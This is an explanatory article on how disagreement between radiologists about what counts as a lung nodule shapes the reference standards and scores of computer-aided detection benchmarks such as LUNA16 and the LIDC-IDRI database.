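# How radiologists' disagreement about lung nodules affects benchmarks of computer-aided detection

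## Lung nodules, detection software and how it is scored

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software searches computed tomography (CT) scans for lung nodules, which are small opacities in the lungs. Some nodules are early cancers, though most small ones are benign. Developers test a CAD system by comparing its marks with a list of nodules that radiologists drew up from the same scans. Radiologists often disagree about what belongs on the list, so a system's score depends partly on who read the scans and on the rule used to combine their readings.

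### What a CT scan shows

A CT scanner passes X-rays through the chest from many angles, and a computer reconstructs a stack of cross-sectional images, or slices. The brightness of each point shows how strongly the tissue there absorbs X-rays, measured in Hounsfield units, with air at about −1,000 and water at 0. Healthy lung is mostly air, so it looks dark, while blood vessels, scars and nodules look brighter.

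Slice thickness is the depth of tissue that one image averages together, and it varies a good deal between hospitals. *Deep learning for the detection of benign and malignant pulmonary nodules* (Hendrix, Hendrix and colleagues, 2023) tested software on scans from two Dutch hospitals. The mean thickness was 0.67 mm at one and 2.47 mm at the other, with pixels of roughly 0.7 mm at both. A 5 mm nodule would cross about seven slices at the first hospital and two at the second. Thick slices also blend a small nodule with the air around it, which makes it look fainter.

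Thin slices take radiologists longer to read because each scan contains more images. Dodd, Wagner and colleagues (2004), in *Assessment Methodologies and Statistical Issues for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Lung Nodules*, thought it would be impractical for radiologists to interpret so many images if CT screening became routine, and gave this as a reason for the growing interest in CAD.

### What counts as a nodule

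The current standard definition of a nodule comes from the Fleischner Society, an international society for chest imaging. *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging* (Bankier and colleagues, 2024) defines a nodule as a "circumscribed, typically round opacity" with an average diameter of 30 mm or less, and anything larger as a mass. An opacity is any nonspecific area of increased attenuation, whatever its cause. "Nodule" therefore describes how a spot looks, and the term can apply to a cancer, a small lymph node inside the lung or a harmless granuloma.

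The 2024 glossary also raised the lower size limit for nodules. A rounded lesion under 6 mm is now a "micronodule", a term that used to apply only below 3 mm. According to *A new framework for pulmonary nodules* (McIntosh, 2026), the higher threshold is meant to reduce the work-up of small nodules that are probably benign. Detection benchmarks have generally kept 3 mm as their lower limit, so they include lesions now classed as micronodules. Benchmarks can also define shape more loosely. Hendrix and colleagues, for example, asked their radiologists to mark "any round or irregular density" in the lung tissue between 3 and 30 mm.

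Radiologists sort nodules mainly by density:

- A solid nodule has the density of soft tissue throughout.
- A non-solid nodule, which the glossary calls a ground-glass nodule, is a fainter haze.
- A part-solid nodule has both components.
- A calcified nodule contains calcium. Deposits that are central, diffuse or popcorn-like usually point to a benign granuloma or hamartoma, as Snoeckx, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Lung cancer screening with low-dose CT*, note in their recommendations for the European Society of Thoracic Imaging.

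Bankier and colleagues warn that radiologists assign these density types inconsistently, both from one reader to another and when the same reader looks again.

### Why screening programmes look for nodules

Lung cancer is the most commonly diagnosed cancer, with an estimated 2.6 million new cases in 2024 (*Global cancer statistics 2024*). It also causes the most deaths, 1.9 million that year (EMJ, *Global Cancer Statistics Reveal Surging Lifetime Risks*). By the time symptoms appear, most lung cancers are too advanced for complete surgical removal. Screening aims to catch the disease while it is still a small nodule. In the National Lung Screening Trial in the United States, three yearly rounds of low-dose CT cut lung cancer deaths by 20% compared with chest X-rays. Australia now offers low-dose CT screening through its *National Lung Cancer Screening Program* (Australian Department of Health,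 Disability and Ageing, 2026), and a project described on Lung Cancer Europe's *SOLACE+* page will help 19 European countries set up their own programs.

Snoeckx and colleagues sort screening results by the estimated risk of cancer, which determines the follow-up. Up to 80–85% of people get a negative result and return for the next round. An indeterminate nodule, which studies find in 10–20% of people, leads to another CT after one, three or six months to see whether it grows. Only a positive result, meaning a high estimated risk, leads directly to a diagnostic work-up. The US Preventive Services Task Force, quoted in AuntMinnie's *USPSTF's new lung cancer screening guidance lowers starting age*, said the benefit of screening depends on resolving most false alarms with repeat scans instead of invasive procedures.

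### Why the reference standard comes from radiologists

Because of this cautious management, most nodules never reach a pathologist, which limits the tissue diagnoses available for testing software. Dodd and colleagues pointed out that many observed nodules will not undergo biopsy or surgery, and that the surgeon will usually sample only one nodule in a patient with several. Long follow-up can substitute for a tissue diagnosis, since a nodule that stays stable for two years is probably benign, but Hendrix and colleagues found that most reference standards had neither.

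A biopsy is also meant to show whether a nodule is cancerous, whereas a nodule detector should find benign nodules too. Dodd and colleagues therefore separated the two tasks. Researchers need both locations and clinical outcomes to test whether software finds and locates all cancerous nodules. If the software is meant to find and locate all nodules, they need only the locations, which radiologists can supply from the images.

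The result is a reference standard, the list of nodules that the test treats as correct. Older papers often call it "truth", but it can be incomplete because the radiologists look at the same images as the software and can overlook nodules in them. The organisers of LUNA16, a public nodule detection competition that opened in 2016, wrote in their *Announcement (Sept 1, 2017)* that some locations missing from the reference standard "are in fact nodules". They also used those locations to screen entries, and were suspicious of any system that scored very well but rated them as extremely unlikely to be nodules.

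### From marks to a score

A typical CAD system first standardises the scan and restricts the search to the lungs. It then proposes many candidates, so as to miss as few nodules as possible. In *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules*, the paper that describes LUNA16, Setio, Traverso and colleagues (2016) pooled the candidates of five programs. The pool covered 1,166 of 1,186 reference nodules, with about 850 candidates per scan. Finally, the system discards the candidates that look least like nodules and outputs a list of marks, each with a position and a score for how likely it is to be a nodule.

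In clinical use, a radiologist looks at these marks and decides what to do with them. A benchmark leaves the radiologist out and grades the marks directly. LUNA16 did so on 888 scans from LIDC-IDRI, a public database in which four radiologists read each scan. Its reference standard holds the 1,186 nodules of at least 3 mm that three or more of the four had marked. As LUNA16's *Data* page explains, each entry gives the scan, the coordinates of the nodule's centre and its diameter. The scoring then runs as follows:

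1. The evaluation script keeps at most 100 marks per scan, those with the highest scores.
2. A mark is a hit if it lies within the nodule's radius of its centre. For a nodule of diameter *d* centred at (*x*, *y*, *z*) and a mark at (*x′*, *y′*, *z′*), this means (*x* − *x′*)² + (*y* − *y′*)² + (*z* − *z′*)² < (*d*/2)².
3. If several marks hit one nodule, the script keeps the highest-scoring mark and ignores the others.
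4. The script discards marks on excluded findings, which are lesions that the organisers left out of the score, such as nodules that only one or two radiologists had marked.
5. Every remaining mark is a false positive.

The hit rule is strict for small nodules. A mark on a 3 mm nodule must be within 1.5 mm of its centre, so on a scan with 2.5 mm slices, a mark that is one slice off will fail. That error counts twice, as a missed nodule and as a false positive. Other benchmarks have used bounding boxes or required a percentage of overlap, and Dodd and colleagues cite earlier work in which measured accuracy varied considerably with the rule chosen.

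Detection software is scored on its sensitivity, which is the fraction of nodules in the reference standard that it hits, and on its average number of false positives per scan. Both depend on a threshold, the lowest score at which a mark counts. Lowering the threshold lets in more marks, which tends to raise both sensitivity and false positives. The free-response (FROC) curve shows how the two change with the threshold, with false positives per scan on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis.

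LUNA16 ranked systems by a single score taken from the curve, the average of the sensitivities at 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4 and 8 false positives per scan. An earlier competition, ANODE09, had introduced this score. CUMedVis, a 2016 entry, had sensitivities of 0.677, 0.834, 0.927, 0.972, 0.981, 0.983 and 0.983, which average 0.908. Another entry, JackFPR, had a higher sensitivity at 1/8, 0.734, but a lower one at every other point, and averaged 0.872.

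Three of the seven points lie below one false positive per scan. A rate of 1/8 allows only 111 false positives across 888 scans, and a few dozen disputed spots with high scores can account for much of that total.

The mix of nodule types in the reference list also affects the overall score. The list contained 933 solid nodules, 189 part-solid and 64 non-solid. Visia CT Lung, a commercial product for finding solid nodules, scored 0.775 on the solid nodules and 0.033 on the non-solid ones, yet it scored 0.715 overall.

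When the organisers closed the competition in January 2018, the scores of complete systems on the LUNA16 leaderboard ranged from 0.543 to 0.951. Those scores are too old to be a good guide to current software, but the scoring rules were still in use in 2023, when Hendrix and colleagues graded their system on hospital scans with LUNA16's scripts. A panel of five radiologists replaced the original four.

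Papers usually report a 95% confidence interval for such results, computed by bootstrapping, which means drawing scans at random with replacement and recomputing the score, typically 1,000 times. The interval shows how much the score might vary with a different sample of patients. Each scan keeps the same reference nodules in every draw, so radiologists' disagreement about those nodules does not widen the interval.

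### A worked example

Suppose a CAD system reads 10 scans containing 20 reference nodules and produces 25 marks. Sixteen marks each hit a different nodule. One is a second mark on one of those nodules, and one lands on an excluded finding, so the script ignores both. The other seven are false positives. Sensitivity is 16/20 = 0.80, at 7/10 = 0.7 false positives per scan.

Now suppose that a different panel reads the same scans and replaces two nodules on the list. It removes two that the software had missed, because the new readers take them for scars, and they do not count as excluded findings. It adds two spots that the software had marked and that had counted as false positives. One of those marks had a score above 0.9 and the other between 0.7 and 0.9. The list still has 20 nodules, and the software's 25 marks are unchanged.

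| Lowest score kept | Marks kept | Original list: hits | Original list: sensitivity | Original list: false positives per scan | Changed list: hits | Changed list: sensitivity | Changed list: false positives per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.0 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| No limit | 25 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.7 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.5 |

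When all the marks are counted, sensitivity rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and false positives fall from 0.7 to 0.5 per scan. The seven-point score rises more, from 0.73 to 0.89, if straight lines join the four points of each curve and sensitivity stays at its last value once the marks run out. Most of that gain comes from the left end of the curve, where the two confident "errors" had lowered the score.

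The score could as easily have fallen. If the new panel had removed two nodules that the software had marked and added two lesions that it had not, sensitivity would have dropped to 14/20, or 0.70. The software's marks on the two removed nodules would have become false positives, bringing the rate to 0.9 per scan.

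## Why radiologists mark different nodules

In the worked example, the second panel judged two of the first panel's nodules to be scars and added two spots that the first panel had left out. Experienced radiologists disagree in the same ways on real scans. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)* (Armato, McNitt-Gray and colleagues, 2007), a study of the panels behind the LIDC-IDRI database, divides the reader's decision into three judgements: whether a structure is abnormal or part of the normal anatomy, whether it falls within the size limits, and whether its features make it a nodule or some other kind of lesion. All three are subjective, and a disagreement on any of them changes the list of nodules.

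### Is the structure abnormal?

Blood vessels are the most common look-alikes. A vessel that runs straight through an axial slice (a horizontal cross-section of the body) appears as a small bright disc, like a nodule. Readers tell the two apart by scrolling through neighbouring slices, where a vessel continues, often shifting sideways or branching, while a small nodule disappears within a few millimetres. Thin slices show small nodules better, but each slice contains such a short length of vessel that normal vessels look more like nodules.

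Rubin, Lyo and colleagues (2005), in *Pulmonary Nodules on Multi–Detector Row CT Scans*, sorted 936 marks that two thoracic radiologists had rejected as nodules. Small peripheral vessels accounted for 584 of them, mostly at branch points, and central vessels for another 30. Scars, collapsed lung tissue and other shapeless opacities made up 220, thickened airway walls 67 and motion artefacts 35. These proportions mainly reflect the mistakes of the CAD system. Three radiologists also contributed marks, but they averaged fewer than two false positives each per scan on 20 scans, so they can have made only about 110 of the 936. More than half of the shapeless opacities came from four patients, two with emphysema and two with scars or collapsed tissue in several places. A few scans of damaged lungs can therefore supply a large share of the doubtful spots in a test set.

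Maximum intensity projections resolve many doubts about whether a spot is a nodule or a vessel. A projection merges several millimetres of slices into one image and keeps the brightest value at each point, so a vessel shows up as a line. The review *Lung Nodule and Cancer Detection in CT Screening* (Rubin, 2015) gives the example of two round 4 mm spots that look alike on a 1.25 mm slice. A 7 mm projection shows that one is a nodule and the other is part of a vessel. Projections help less experienced readers most, which narrows the gap between readers, although one analysis found no significant benefit for ground-glass nodules. The LIDC's readers had only axial slices, without projections or views in other planes. Armato and colleagues expected that projections would have affected how much the readers varied when they worked alone.

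Some true nodules also stand out less than others. Rubin shows two 12 mm nodules, one easy to spot in clear lung and the other much less conspicuous beside vessels 5–8 mm wide. Non-solid nodules are hard to see because they are faint. In the studies he reviewed, readers did better when the nodules were larger, more of them were solid and the slices were thinner. Both sensitivity and agreement fell substantially for nodules smaller than about 8–10 mm, which make up most of the nodules in a typical benchmark.

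### How large is it?

Two readers can agree that a spot is abnormal and still differ over whether it reaches the lower size limit. Many nodules have irregular or blurred edges, so the reader has to choose where to place the ends of the measuring line. Gierada, Pilgram and colleagues (2008), in *Lung Cancer*, had 16 radiologists read the same screening images and record whether each nodule measured at least 4 mm. For one small opacity in the left upper lobe, seven readers measured less than 4 mm, three measured 4 mm, three measured 5 mm and three recorded no nodule. Readers who recorded a nodule all agreed that it reached 4 mm only when their average measurement was about 6 mm.

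Measurement accounted for much of the disagreement near the 4 mm size limit, but removing the limit did not improve agreement overall. Gierada and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that equals 1 for full agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.64 for whether a case contained a noncalcified nodule of at least 4 mm, and 0.60 for whether it contained any noncalcified nodule. If measurement had been the main problem, kappa should have been clearly higher without the size limit.

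### Does it count as a nodule?

Readers can also agree on what they see but classify it differently. In another of Gierada's cases, an irregular opacity lay in the right lower lobe beside a calcified pleural plaque, a hardened patch on the membrane around the lung. Ten readers recorded a nodule of at least 4 mm and six recorded none. Eleven of the 16 added comments about probable collapsed tissue, scarring or asbestos exposure, so they evidently interpreted the lesion similarly, but seven of them recorded a nodule and four did not. All 16 had viewed training slides that showed scars and bands of collapsed tissue as examples of false nodules.

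Radiologists may also disagree about lesions on the pleura or on a fissure, the boundary between two lobes. Many of the smooth, lens-shaped or triangular ones are small lymph nodes. A radiologist who recognises one as harmless may leave it unmarked, while another marks it because it is a small opacity in the lung.

Written instructions settle some of these cases. *LUCQUE* (Topalis, Lemaréchal and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 1,678 lung screening scans from Québec, in which one radiologist outlined the nodules. The annotation guide covered all nodules above 3 mm, with separate labels for calcified nodules and for smooth ones next to the pleura. Of the 1,661 solid nodules listed, 555 had a typically benign pattern of calcification and 106 were smooth nodules next to the pleura. Rubin and colleagues, by contrast, told their readers to mark only noncalcified nodules, which would have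 excluded a third of LUCQUE's solid nodules. Neither set of instructions included a test for telling a nodule from a scar, so readers had to decide for themselves.

### Overlooked or rejected

A radiologist may leave a nodule unmarked because they never looked at it (a search error) or because they saw it and dismissed it, perhaps as a vessel or a scar (a decision error). Studies that collect only marks cannot separate the two. Gierada and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their study, where readers did not record lesions that they had seen and judged unimportant. The LIDC study had the same problem.

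Eye tracking gives some idea of why radiologists miss nodules. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* summarises early experiments in which Kundel and Nodine recorded where radiologists looked as they searched chest X-rays for nodules. They classed a miss as a search error if the radiologist's gaze never settled on the nodule, a recognition error if it settled within 2.8 degrees of the nodule for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if it stayed there longer. They took the shorter looks to mean that the radiologist had not picked the nodule out from its background. About 30% of the errors were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

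A CT scan gives readers far more to search. In *Characterizing Search, Recognition, and Decision in the Detection of Lung Nodules*, Rubin, Roos and colleagues (2015) tracked the gaze of 13 radiologists as they read 40 scans. The researchers had inserted 157 artificial 5 mm nodules, so they knew what the readers should have found. They counted a nodule as searched if the reader's gaze came within 50 pixels of it, or roughly 3 cm. Readers covered an average of only 26.7% of the lung by this measure, in a little over three minutes per scan. They searched between 86 and 143 of the nodules and found between 47 and 114, a sensitivity of 0.30 to 0.73. Those who covered more of the lung tended to find more nodules.

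In Rubin's review, on average, about 25% of the nodules lay outside the region that a reader had searched, and readers found 65% of those inside it. Of every 100 nodules, readers therefore missed about 25 outside the searched region and about 26 inside it, so search errors made up roughly half of the misses. The true share may be higher, because a reader can look within 3 cm of a nodule without noticing it. However, real panels probably make more decision errors than the readers in this experiment, who were looking for uniform artificial nodules, few of which would have resembled a scar or a lymph node.

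Radiologists also search scans differently. Drew and colleagues, whose work Rubin summarises, divided them into "drillers", who keep their eyes on one part of the lung while scrolling quickly through the slices, and "scanners", who search each slice before moving to the next. Drillers found 60% of the nodules and scanners 48%. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, a review of how people read three-dimensional scans, Drew and colleagues also found relatively few decision errors on CT and a different mix of errors in each group.

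Radiologists are more likely to miss a finding when a scan contains several. They call it "satisfaction of search" when one finding draws attention away from another. This effect explained six of 14 lung cancers missed on CT in a study by White and colleagues, cited by Rubin and colleagues. A second nodule can also draw a reader's attention away from one already detected. In *Observer variability for Lung-RADS categorisation of lung cancer screening CTs*, seven readers assigned each scan a risk category based on its most worrying nodule. For one patient with cancer, four readers based the category on a benign nodule instead of the cancer.

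Reviews of missed cancers show that both kinds of error also occur outside the laboratory. Rubin describes a study of 104 patients whose cancer was found at a yearly repeat scan. When the investigators reviewed the earlier scans, they could not see the cancer in 23% of patients. In 54% the cancer was visible but nobody had identified it, and in the other 23% a radiologist had identified the lesion but had not classified it as malignant. Of the 56 visible but unidentified cancers, 21 were about as large as the surrounding vessels and 17 were smaller than 3 mm.

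Radiologists also disagree when they have almost nothing to search for. In *Evaluation of reader variability in the interpretation of follow-up CT scans*, Singh, Pinsky and colleagues (2011) gave nine radiologists selected images of nodules from one-year screening scans and the matching images from the first scan, and asked whether each nodule had already been present a year earlier. For 19 of the 95 nodules, at least one reader said it had not. One such answer was enough to put a nodule in that group, so the figure does not show how evenly the readers were split.

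When a panel draws up a reference standard, showing readers one another's marks can correct a search error, because it directs them to a spot they had not examined. It may do little to resolve a disagreement about whether a spot is a scar.

### How much readers differ

Gierada and colleagues recruited their 16 readers from ten centres in the National Lung Screening Trial. The readers had interpreted CT scans for 18 years on average. Each read images from 135 participants, whom the researchers had selected according to the trial's original readings:

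- 75 had a noncalcified nodule of at least 4 mm, which made the screening result positive.
- 20 had only smaller noncalcified nodules, sometimes with calcified ones.
- 20 had calcified nodules only.
- 20 had no nodules.

Kappa was 0.58 for these four categories and 0.64 for positive versus negative results. On average, two readers agreed on the screening result in 82% of cases, and all 16 agreed in 60 of the 135. Individual readers called between 33% and 66% of cases positive. Readers recorded an average of 93 noncalcified nodules of at least 4 mm, and some recorded more than twice as many as others. For smaller nodules, some readers' counts were several times as high as others'.

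Most of the image sets contained only 12 slices around the chosen lesion, which probably reduced disagreement because readers had little lung to search. An earlier study at a single institution, which used whole scans, had found kappas of 0.23 to 0.46 for its three pairs of readers. Two readers in the Early Lung Cancer Action Project also read whole scans but had a kappa of 0.91. That project's slices were 10 mm thick and probably hid many of the small lesions that cause disagreement. The readers in a small group may also happen to have similar or very different habits. Among Gierada's readers, the kappa for a single pair ranged from 0.40 to 0.82.

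Rubin and colleagues compared readers nodule by nodule on whole scans. Three radiologists marked noncalcified nodules of at least 3 mm on scans of 20 outpatients, which averaged 540 slices, and rated their confidence in each mark from 1 to 5. Two other thoracic radiologists then agreed on a reference standard of 195 nodules. They reviewed every location that a reader or a CAD system had marked, without knowing which had marked it, and also did their own search of the scans.

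The main results count marks with a confidence of at least 3, which the researchers considered reportable in clinical practice. A single reader found 50% of the nodules on average (range 41% to 60%), and two readers together found 63%. Only 33% of the nodules were found by all three readers, but this rose to 64% for nodules of at least 5 mm.

If the readers had missed nodules independently, at least one of two readers would have found about 75% of the nodules, and all three would have found the same 12% or so. Their actual results overlapped much more, which suggests that some nodules were easy for everyone and others hard for everyone. The published percentages imply that all three readers missed more than a quarter of the nodules. But the readers seldom seem to have made the same false mark, since a single reader made 1.4 false positives per scan and a pair made 2.8 to 3.0, about twice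 as many.

These percentages come from a small and uneven sample. One patient had 65 of the 195 nodules, so performance on that scan weighs heavily in every average. The patients also had suspected nodules before their scans, unlike most people in a screening programme.

### One reader at two times

A radiologist can mark different nodules when reading the same scan a second time. Topalis and colleagues measured this on 51 of the LUCQUE scans. The dataset's original annotator, a radiologist with four years of experience, reread the scans at least four months later, and a first-year radiology resident also read them. Topalis and colleagues counted two outlines as a match if they overlapped at all. They excluded nodules smaller than 34 mm³ (about 4 mm across) in both readings, and disagreement is usually greatest for nodules this small.

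| Second reading by | Nodules in both readings | Only in the original reading | Only in the second reading | Sensitivity of the second reading, with the original as reference | Sensitivity of the original reading, with the second as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same radiologist | 56 | 6 | 21 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| First-year resident | 32 | 29 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.82 |

In a second reading of 51 LUCQUE scans, the radiologist found 56 of the original 62 nodules and added 21 new ones. LUCQUE's reference standard is based on the original reading, so a CAD system that reproduced the second reading exactly would have a sensitivity of 0.90 at 0.41 false positives per scan. Two of the seven false positive rates used in LUNA16's ranking score, 1/8 and 1/4 per scan, are lower than that. The researchers chose the 51 scans to cover a range of screening results, so the false positive rate for the full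 dataset may differ.

The resident found 32 of the original 61 nodules and added seven. (The original total is 61 here and 62 above because a nodule near the size limit counted if either of the two readings put it above 34 mm³.) This result combines ordinary variation between people with a difference in training, so it is not a measure of how far two qualified radiologists would differ. It is also unclear whether the resident overlooked the other 29 nodules or rejected them. Still, the choice of reader can change a reference standard substantially. With the resident's list as the standard, the radiologist's original reading would have had 29 false positives, or 0.57 per scan. Topalis and colleagues regard the resident's sensitivity of 0.52 as in line with earlier results from experienced LIDC radiologists, but that earlier work scored each radiologist against panels rather than one colleague.

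Radiologists with long experience are inconsistent too. In *The clinical impact of observer variability in lung nodule classification in children* (Brok, Shelmerdine and colleagues, 2022), five radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience, read the CT scans of 15 children with Wilms tumour, a kidney cancer. They read the scans twice, six months apart. As a group they found 73 nodules in each round, but some of the nodules differed. All five readers found 28 of the 73 in the first round and 23 in the second. Individual readers agreed with themselves on 63% to 76% of nodules. LUCQUE's radiologist marked 56 of 83 nodules (67%) both times, which is similar if both teams counted agreement in the same way.

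The children's scans had thin slices and no motion artefacts, so poor image quality does not explain the variation. Differences in training or instructions cannot explain why the same reader marked different nodules on a second reading. Better definitions might bring readers closer together, but some disagreement would remain.

### Why kappa and sensitivity are hard to compare

Some of these studies report kappa and others report sensitivity, and the two cannot go on one scale. Kappa compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for researchers, gives its general form:

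κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Gierada's readers agreed on 82% of cases. They called about half the cases positive, so chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. The researchers could calculate kappa because each reader gave an answer for all 135 cases, which let them count the cases that both readers called negative.

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, requires a count of the places where both readers saw no nodule. Readers mark only the nodules they find, and a lung has no fixed number of places where a nodule could be, so this count doesn't exist. *Frequency and characteristics of pulmonary nodules in children at computed tomography* reports that a kappa for individual nodules was impossible for this reason, and gives agreement by patient and by lobe instead. Two readers who agree that a lobe contains nodules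 may still have marked different ones.

The LUCQUE comparison with the resident shows how much kappa depends on the number of places that both readers left unmarked. Both readers marked 32 nodules, and 36 more appeared on only one reader's list. Someone must choose how to count the unmarked places, for example by dividing each of the 51 scans into the five lobes of the lungs or into the 18 segments that LUCQUE uses. For simplicity, the table assumes that no two of the 68 nodules share a lobe or a segment.

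| Places counted | Places that neither reader marked | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 68 marked nodules | 0 | −0.20 |
| Five lobes per scan | 187 | 0.56 |
| 18 segments per scan | 850 | 0.62 |
| An unlimited number | No limit | 0.64 |

The readers' marks are the same in every row. Counting only marked nodules makes agreement look worse than chance, because it leaves out all the lung that both readers considered clear. The LIDC's pairwise kappas, which averaged 0.25 when readers worked alone, also came from an inventory of lesions that someone had marked, so they are not comparable with Gierada's.

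The last row follows the approach in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* (Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues, 2017), which assumes that the number of possible findings is very large. As that number grows, kappa approaches 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*), where *a* is the number of nodules that both readers marked, *b* is the number that only the first reader marked, and *c* is the number that only the second reader marked. Here that gives 64/100. The formula doesn't require a count of negatives and treats the two readers equally.

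Sensitivity does not need a count of negatives either, but one reader's list must serve as the reference. For the radiologist and the resident, sensitivity is 0.52 or 0.82, depending on whose list is used. Kappa calculated by case avoids that choice but can hide disagreement about individual nodules. If two readers mark different nodules in the same patient, both call the case positive, and kappa counts this as agreement. A detection benchmark would record a miss and a false positive.

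## How the LIDC measured disagreement between four radiologists

The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) aimed to give developers of CAD systems a shared collection of CT scans with the nodules already marked. The US National Cancer Institute invited applications in 2000 and chose five institutions: Cornell University, the University of California, Los Angeles, and the universities of Chicago, Iowa and Michigan. The institutions decided to record their radiologists' disagreements instead of resolving them. The database therefore shows how many of four radiologists accepted each nodule, and the organisers of a benchmark can choose how many must accept a nodule for it to count.

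### Why the consortium refused forced consensus

The usual way to settle disagreements was a consensus panel, in which three or more radiologists read a scan separately and then met to discuss the lesions they disagreed about. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) Data Collection Process for Nodule Detection* (McNitt-Gray, Armato and colleagues, 2007) explains why the LIDC did not use one. Its radiologists worked at widely separated centres and had several hundred scans to read, so regular meetings would have been difficult, if not impossible. Consensus panels also often adopt the opinion of their "strongest" member. Finally, a panel's agreed list doesn't show where its members differed, which researchers may want to know.

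The consortium objected on principle to the notion of a single truth before it collected any scans. In *Lung Image Database Consortium*, Armato, McLennan and colleagues (2004) called this notion "a fallacy" because even experienced specialists disagree. They wanted developers of CAD systems to understand how much the truth could vary.

The consortium also found it hard to define a nodule. The 2004 paper shows a lesion that looks like a textbook nodule on one slice but has an irregular shape when followed across several. The Fleischner Society's definition at the time did not settle whether such a lesion was a nodule. The consortium came to see nodules as a range of appearances within a wider range of "focal abnormalities", which also includes linear scars and poorly defined opacities. It began a library of example images to help radiologists place lesions within this range. But it deliberately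 left "nodule" undefined, according to the paper that describes the finished database, *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (Armato, McLennan and colleagues, 2011). Each radiologist applied their own idea of a nodule, so some disagreement was to be expected.

### What the radiologists marked

The instructions divided lesions into three categories.

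| Category | What belonged in it | What the radiologist recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule of 3 mm or more | Any nodule from 3 to 30 mm across, whether it looked benign or malignant | An outline on every slice where the nodule appeared, and ratings of features such as its margin and solidity |
| Nodule under 3 mm | Only nodules that were not clearly benign | A point at the centre |
| Non-nodule of 3 mm or more | Other lesions, such as scars, collapsed tissue and changes after surgery, and anything over 30 mm | A point at the centre |

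The 3 mm limit was a compromise. Some researchers thought nodules under 5 mm had little clinical importance, while others did not want to exclude lesions of 1–2 mm before anyone knew the benefit of finding very small cancers. Outlining nodules also took a lot of time, so the consortium had a practical reason to leave out the smallest.

Radiologists did not mark clearly benign nodules under 3 mm or non-nodules under 3 mm. A missing mark can therefore also mean that the reader saw a lesion but thought it too small and harmless to record. The non-nodule marks are incomplete because the consortium meant them as a guide to other abnormalities, not as a full inventory.

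### Two reads of each scan

The institution that supplied a scan sent it to the other four, and one radiologist at each read it. Nobody read scans from their own institution, so no reader could already know the patient's outcome.

In the blinded read, each radiologist worked alone. In the unblinded read, each reviewed the scan again with all four sets of marks on the screen. They could tell which marks were their own, but not who had made the others. They could keep, delete or reclassify their own marks and add new ones. They had to look at every nodule mark of either size but could skip the non-nodule marks. They did not discuss the scan with one another, and nobody tried to make their final marks match.

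In the second read, the radiologists mostly reviewed existing marks. In the first 30 scans, they added only one lesion that nobody had marked before, and it was a non-nodule. A nodule that all four missed in the blinded read would probably stay out of the database.

The consortium had planned to publish the results of both reads, but the public files contain only the final marks, so users cannot see what the radiologists marked when they worked alone. The files also omit the readers' identities and do not list the four readers in a consistent order, which prevents users from following one radiologist from scan to scan. A study of the first 30 scans provides both kinds of information.

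### Results for the first 30 scans

For this 2007 study, Armato and colleagues used six scans from each of five institutions, with slices 1.25 to 3 mm thick. The readers were five thoracic radiologists, each with at least 15 years' experience, who had helped design the reading process and the three categories. Each read the 24 scans from the other four institutions, so every scan had four readers. One investigator then grouped the marks that appeared to belong to the same lesion.

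The readers marked 466 lesions in all. Armato and colleagues call the first category "nodule" and the second "micronodule", using the latter term more narrowly than the 2024 Fleischner glossary does. The number of lesions that at least one reader marked as a nodule fell from 71 in the blinded read to 59 after the unblinded read.

| Readers who marked the lesion as a nodule of 3 mm or more | Lesions after the blinded read | Lesions after the unblinded read |
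|---|---|---|
| Four | 24 (34%) | 27 (46%) |
| Three | 3 (4%) | 3 (5%) |
| Two | 15 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
| One | 29 (41%) | 17 (29%) |
| Total | 71 | 59 |

Full agreement rose from 34% to 46%, but only three more lesions had four nodule marks. Most of the rise came from the smaller total, which fell because twelve lesions that a single reader had called nodules lost that mark in the second read. If the total had stayed at 71, full agreement would have reached only 38%. The number of lesions with at least two nodule marks was 42 after both reads.

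A reference standard built from the final marks would contain 27 nodules if all four readers had to mark each one, and 59 if one reader was enough. Armato and colleagues left that choice to the developers who would use the scans.

These numbers are small and have no confidence intervals. Each radiologist read a different set of 24 scans, which ruled out more advanced statistics. The institutions had chosen scans with no more than about six nodules each. The readers had no clinical information, and they sorted lesions into categories that radiologists do not use in ordinary practice. Grouping the marks differently would have changed the counts slightly.

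The paper also gives two different totals for the lesions that still had marks after the unblinded read. The results section gives 443, which matches the other figures, since 23 of the 466 lesions had marks only in the blinded read. The discussion gives 463, which looks like a mistake. All four readers put 82 lesions in the same category, which is 17.7% of 463 but 18.5% of 443. The discussion gives the share as 17.7%.

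### What the readers changed

All four readers left their marks unchanged on only 145 of the 466 lesions. At least one reader added a mark to 264 lesions, removed one from 75 and changed the category of 30. Some lesions had more than one kind of change. The number of changes varied greatly between readers. The table counts marks in all three categories.

| Reader | Marks after the blinded read | Added | Removed | Moved to another category | Marks after the unblinded read |
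|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 159 | 131 | 4 | 2 | 286 |
| B | 115 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 122 |
| C | 282 | 88 | 38 | 9 | 332 |
| D | 131 | 32 | 21 | 8 | 142 |
| E | 179 | 92 | 12 | 17 | 259 |

Reader A added 131 marks and reader B added 7, although both were senior specialists with the same instructions. Radiologists evidently differ in how readily they adopt a colleague's mark, as well as in what they mark initially.

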